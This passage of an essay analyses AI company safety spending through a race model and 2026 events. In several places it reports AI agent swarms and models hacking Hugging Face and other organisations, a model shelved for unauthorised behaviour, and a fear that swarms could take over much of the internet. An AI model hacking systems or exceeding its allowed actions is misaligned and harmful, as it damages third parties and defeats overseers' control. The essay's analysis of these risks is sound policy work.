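Nothing suggests OpenAI's leaders thought the danger had passed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones, which is a possible reason for moving money away from the team.

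Office politics also seems to have mattered. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he stopped directing the team after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's compute shortage then got worse because nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. A budget that depends on one powerful sponsor fits the interest-driven explanation better than the threat-driven one, though the interests here were those of groups inside a company.

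### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why developers who fear an AI disaster might still neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

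A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is **enmity**, or how much each team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in ability matter more than skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

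- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* at 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.5. Halving their enmity raises it to 1, while five teams with full enmity choose 0.2.

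Knowing more about capability raises the probability of disaster in all three examples. The table gives that probability for each, again with *μ* at 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate, and a leader does the same to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. Publishing measures of AI progress, as Anthropic has done, could therefore put more pressure on competitors, although it also helps the public see how fast the technology is moving.

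In the model, *e* could stand for a government's fear that a hostile state will dominate it or a company's fear of losing its market. Rendall and colleagues warn that competition between the United States and China could cause a race to the bottom on safety, but the model predicts the same race among companies that never think about China. Low safety spending therefore doesn't show whether the cause is the threat from a rival state or commercial rivalry.

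When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead over the nearest rival. That rival can catch up only by accepting more risk, and it will not try if the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the gap in capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

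Suppose the leading AI developer's closest American competitor is three months behind and its closest Chinese competitor is nine months behind. If we measure capability in months and let rivals differ in how much they would mind the leader winning, the Chinese developer would have to mind three times as much as the American one before it put more pressure on safety. On those numbers, competition among American companies probably limits their caution more than competition with China does.

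The model leaves out any reward for being safe. Amodei thinks this reward is large and calls the result a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies then usually became much more interested in those practices, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

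His argument can easily be added to the model. If each unit of safety also brings a benefit *b* in recruits and customers, whether or not the team wins, equilibrium safety becomes (*μ*/*e*)(1/*n* + *b*). For two teams with full enmity, a *b* of 0.25 would raise it from 0.5 to 0.75. Commercial interest can therefore increase safety as well as reduce it, and high safety spending doesn't prove that a company is acting against its interests.

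Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead this race to the top, which encourages others to do both. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low. In the model, the company would be raising *b* while adding one to *n*. Adding a second team lowers safety much more than adding a sixth, so the objection was stronger when there were fewer serious competitors.

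### What the companies gave up in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic then gave up some training time and moved staff.

| When | Company | What it did |
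|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By November | Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 others |
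| November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model until January |

On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Fortune reported the company's two-week pause. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

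These actions cost more than statements, but the cost is easy to exaggerate. A two-week pause lasts about 4 percent of a year. If customers want more computing capacity than a company can supply, the company may be able to serve them with some of its training chips during the pause. The pause would then delay future revenue but bring in some revenue immediately.

Shelving a finished model seems more expensive, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and customers might have bought it. But a model that ignores limits on what it may do could damage those customers' systems, so a company concerned only with profit might have held it back too.

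Moving engineers to safety work is harder to explain as a gesture, because they could have been improving the next product. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic took the first group mainly from teams that train and run its models, and that the second includes some of its senior technical leaders. For comparison, OpenAI's whole Superalignment team had only about 25 members.

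Some of Anthropic's safety work protects its business as well as the public. The company has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and plans to move more research into similar ones to protect its technical secrets. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. A thief who copied a model could misuse it, but could also use it to compete with Anthropic or pass it to a foreign government. Work on alignment and model monitoring is easier to attribute to the hazard threat alone.

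The response was still under way in December. Anthropic's delay was due to run until January, and the transfer of staff was not finished. OpenAI had said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that outsiders cannot easily check. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno points out that both companies kept releasing advanced models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it delayed their successor.

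Safety received 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week ending 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Because this figure predates the industry's alarm, it could provide a good test of how deep the change went. If the share were still 6 percent in the first half of 2027, the pauses and transfers would look like a brief reaction. A share of 12 percent or more, measured the same way, would mean that Anthropic had changed how it divides its research compute.

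### Hazard, customers, Congress and shareholders

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave hazards as his reason for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The pauses and transfers followed the attack, which fits his account.

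The November delay did not follow a new incident. Amodei said Anthropic had decided not to train another generation of models until its alignment and security improved. This still fits the threat-driven explanation, because a danger can grow without causing an accident. But without an incident, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement of the danger, and Anthropic had several other reasons to look careful.

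AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own technology just as they needed fresh capital before going public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Investors can also take warnings about a product's dangers as evidence of its power.

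*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. This timing is evidence against the share offering being the whole explanation for the company's caution, because a company that was cautious only to sell its shares could have relaxed after the sale. However, a listed company still has to care about its share price.

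Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost them much. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, according to CNBC figures cited by Actualno. The company had repeatedly warned buyers that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. One day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence, but if shareholders reward caution, a delay doesn't show that the company is sacrificing profit.

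Companies also have a political motive to spend on safety. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and in his November essay Amodei proposed an AI law that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and limits on using AI to improve AI without human control. Complying would cost less for a company that already met such rules than for its competitors.

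Anthropic's position on state laws also changed in a direction that might appeal to the new majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked draft bill from the company in October, partly because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, after the elections, Amodei opposed broadly overriding state law. The company may have been adapting to the new Congress or listening to its critics.

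Abiri argues that the case for deregulation survives partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. That fits the lobbying against SB 1047 well, but it fits poorly with the companies' support for mandatory testing. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules and President Trump was refusing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, so the elections can't be the only reason for this support.

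Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. If she is right, the companies would gain from warning about future models even if no regulation followed. This would explain the essays and speeches better than it would explain why companies reassigned engineers, which they would not need to do just to divert attention.

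Employees and customers may have had as much influence as politicians. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly called for a pause, and AP reports that the companies used his post to draw attention to their own safety work. Losing scarce researchers is expensive, as OpenAI found in 2024. Business customers have reason to avoid agents that break into other people's computers, but the AI companies haven't published contracts or cancellations showing how much this affects sales.

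Publicity affected disclosure in at least one case. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. The newspaper's inquiry made the public more likely to find out, but it did not change the hazard.

### Why ask for a common limit

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, the leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

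The February policy is evidence that competition limited Anthropic's caution, since nobody had shown that the models were becoming safer. The November delay went further than that policy seemed to require. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because his competitors were so close. The events of the summer are the most likely reason the company had become more willing to fall behind.

Six weeks is still far less time than Amodei wanted for the industry. In September he suggested that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. He committed Anthropic to admitting **embedded evaluators** (outside experts with almost the same access as employees) whatever its competitors did. But he wanted limits on the pace of development to apply to everyone.

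The race model shows why a company might want such a limit but not adopt it alone. In an example with two companies, full enmity and *μ* at 1, a successful project is worth 1.

| This company's safety | The competitor's safety | This company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.54 |

Without an agreement, both companies choose a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one company becomes completely safe on its own, its chance of winning falls to one in eight and its expected payoff halves. If both become completely safe, each expects 0.50, twice what it expects without an agreement. A company that sincerely fears disaster could therefore keep racing while asking everyone to slow down.

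The last row shows why the companies would need a way to check on each other. Once a competitor has committed to complete safety, a company can gain a little by cutting its own safety to about 0.82. A penalty worth a twentieth of the prize would be enough to remove this temptation if it were certain to be imposed, but that requires somebody who can detect the cheating. Embedded evaluators might detect it, because they could see training plans and computing records that a company would not publish.

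A common limit can also benefit companies that don't fear a disaster. In the contest among four companies described earlier, each spends 18.75 to win a quarter of a market worth 100. If they all agreed to spend half as much, their market shares would stay the same and they would save a total of 37.5. Competition law restricts such agreements for that reason, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

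How a company reallocates its compute would help separate the two motives. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has agreed to slow down, capability research gets 20 percent of compute instead of 66 percent, and customers get 51 percent. A company could find that arrangement quite profitable. Moving compute from paying customers to safety research would be a clearer sacrifice.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In his simulations, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 percent in a more optimistic one. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. These estimates depend on very uncertain assumptions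 about how quickly safety research yields results. But they suggest that a company worried about hazards could reduce the risk substantially without waiting for its competitors to slow down, if it was willing to serve its customers less.

That somewhat weakens the companies' case for a common limit. Competitors' behaviour is a good reason for a company not to slow capability research on its own, but a weaker reason to keep safety at 6 percent of research compute. A developer can free compute for more safety research by serving fewer customers and still train its next model on time, though it would lose revenue, and perhaps customers, to competitors that didn't do the same.

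The US government has so far offered the companies only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

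The accord requires little of a company that wants to keep racing. A common limit needs both a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. Auditors could make cheating easier to detect, but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty under the accord. OpenAI's 2023 promise was also voluntary, and the main consequences of abandoning it were bad publicity and the loss of researchers. The accord's signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips to the other five and would lose sales if they agreed to train fewer models.
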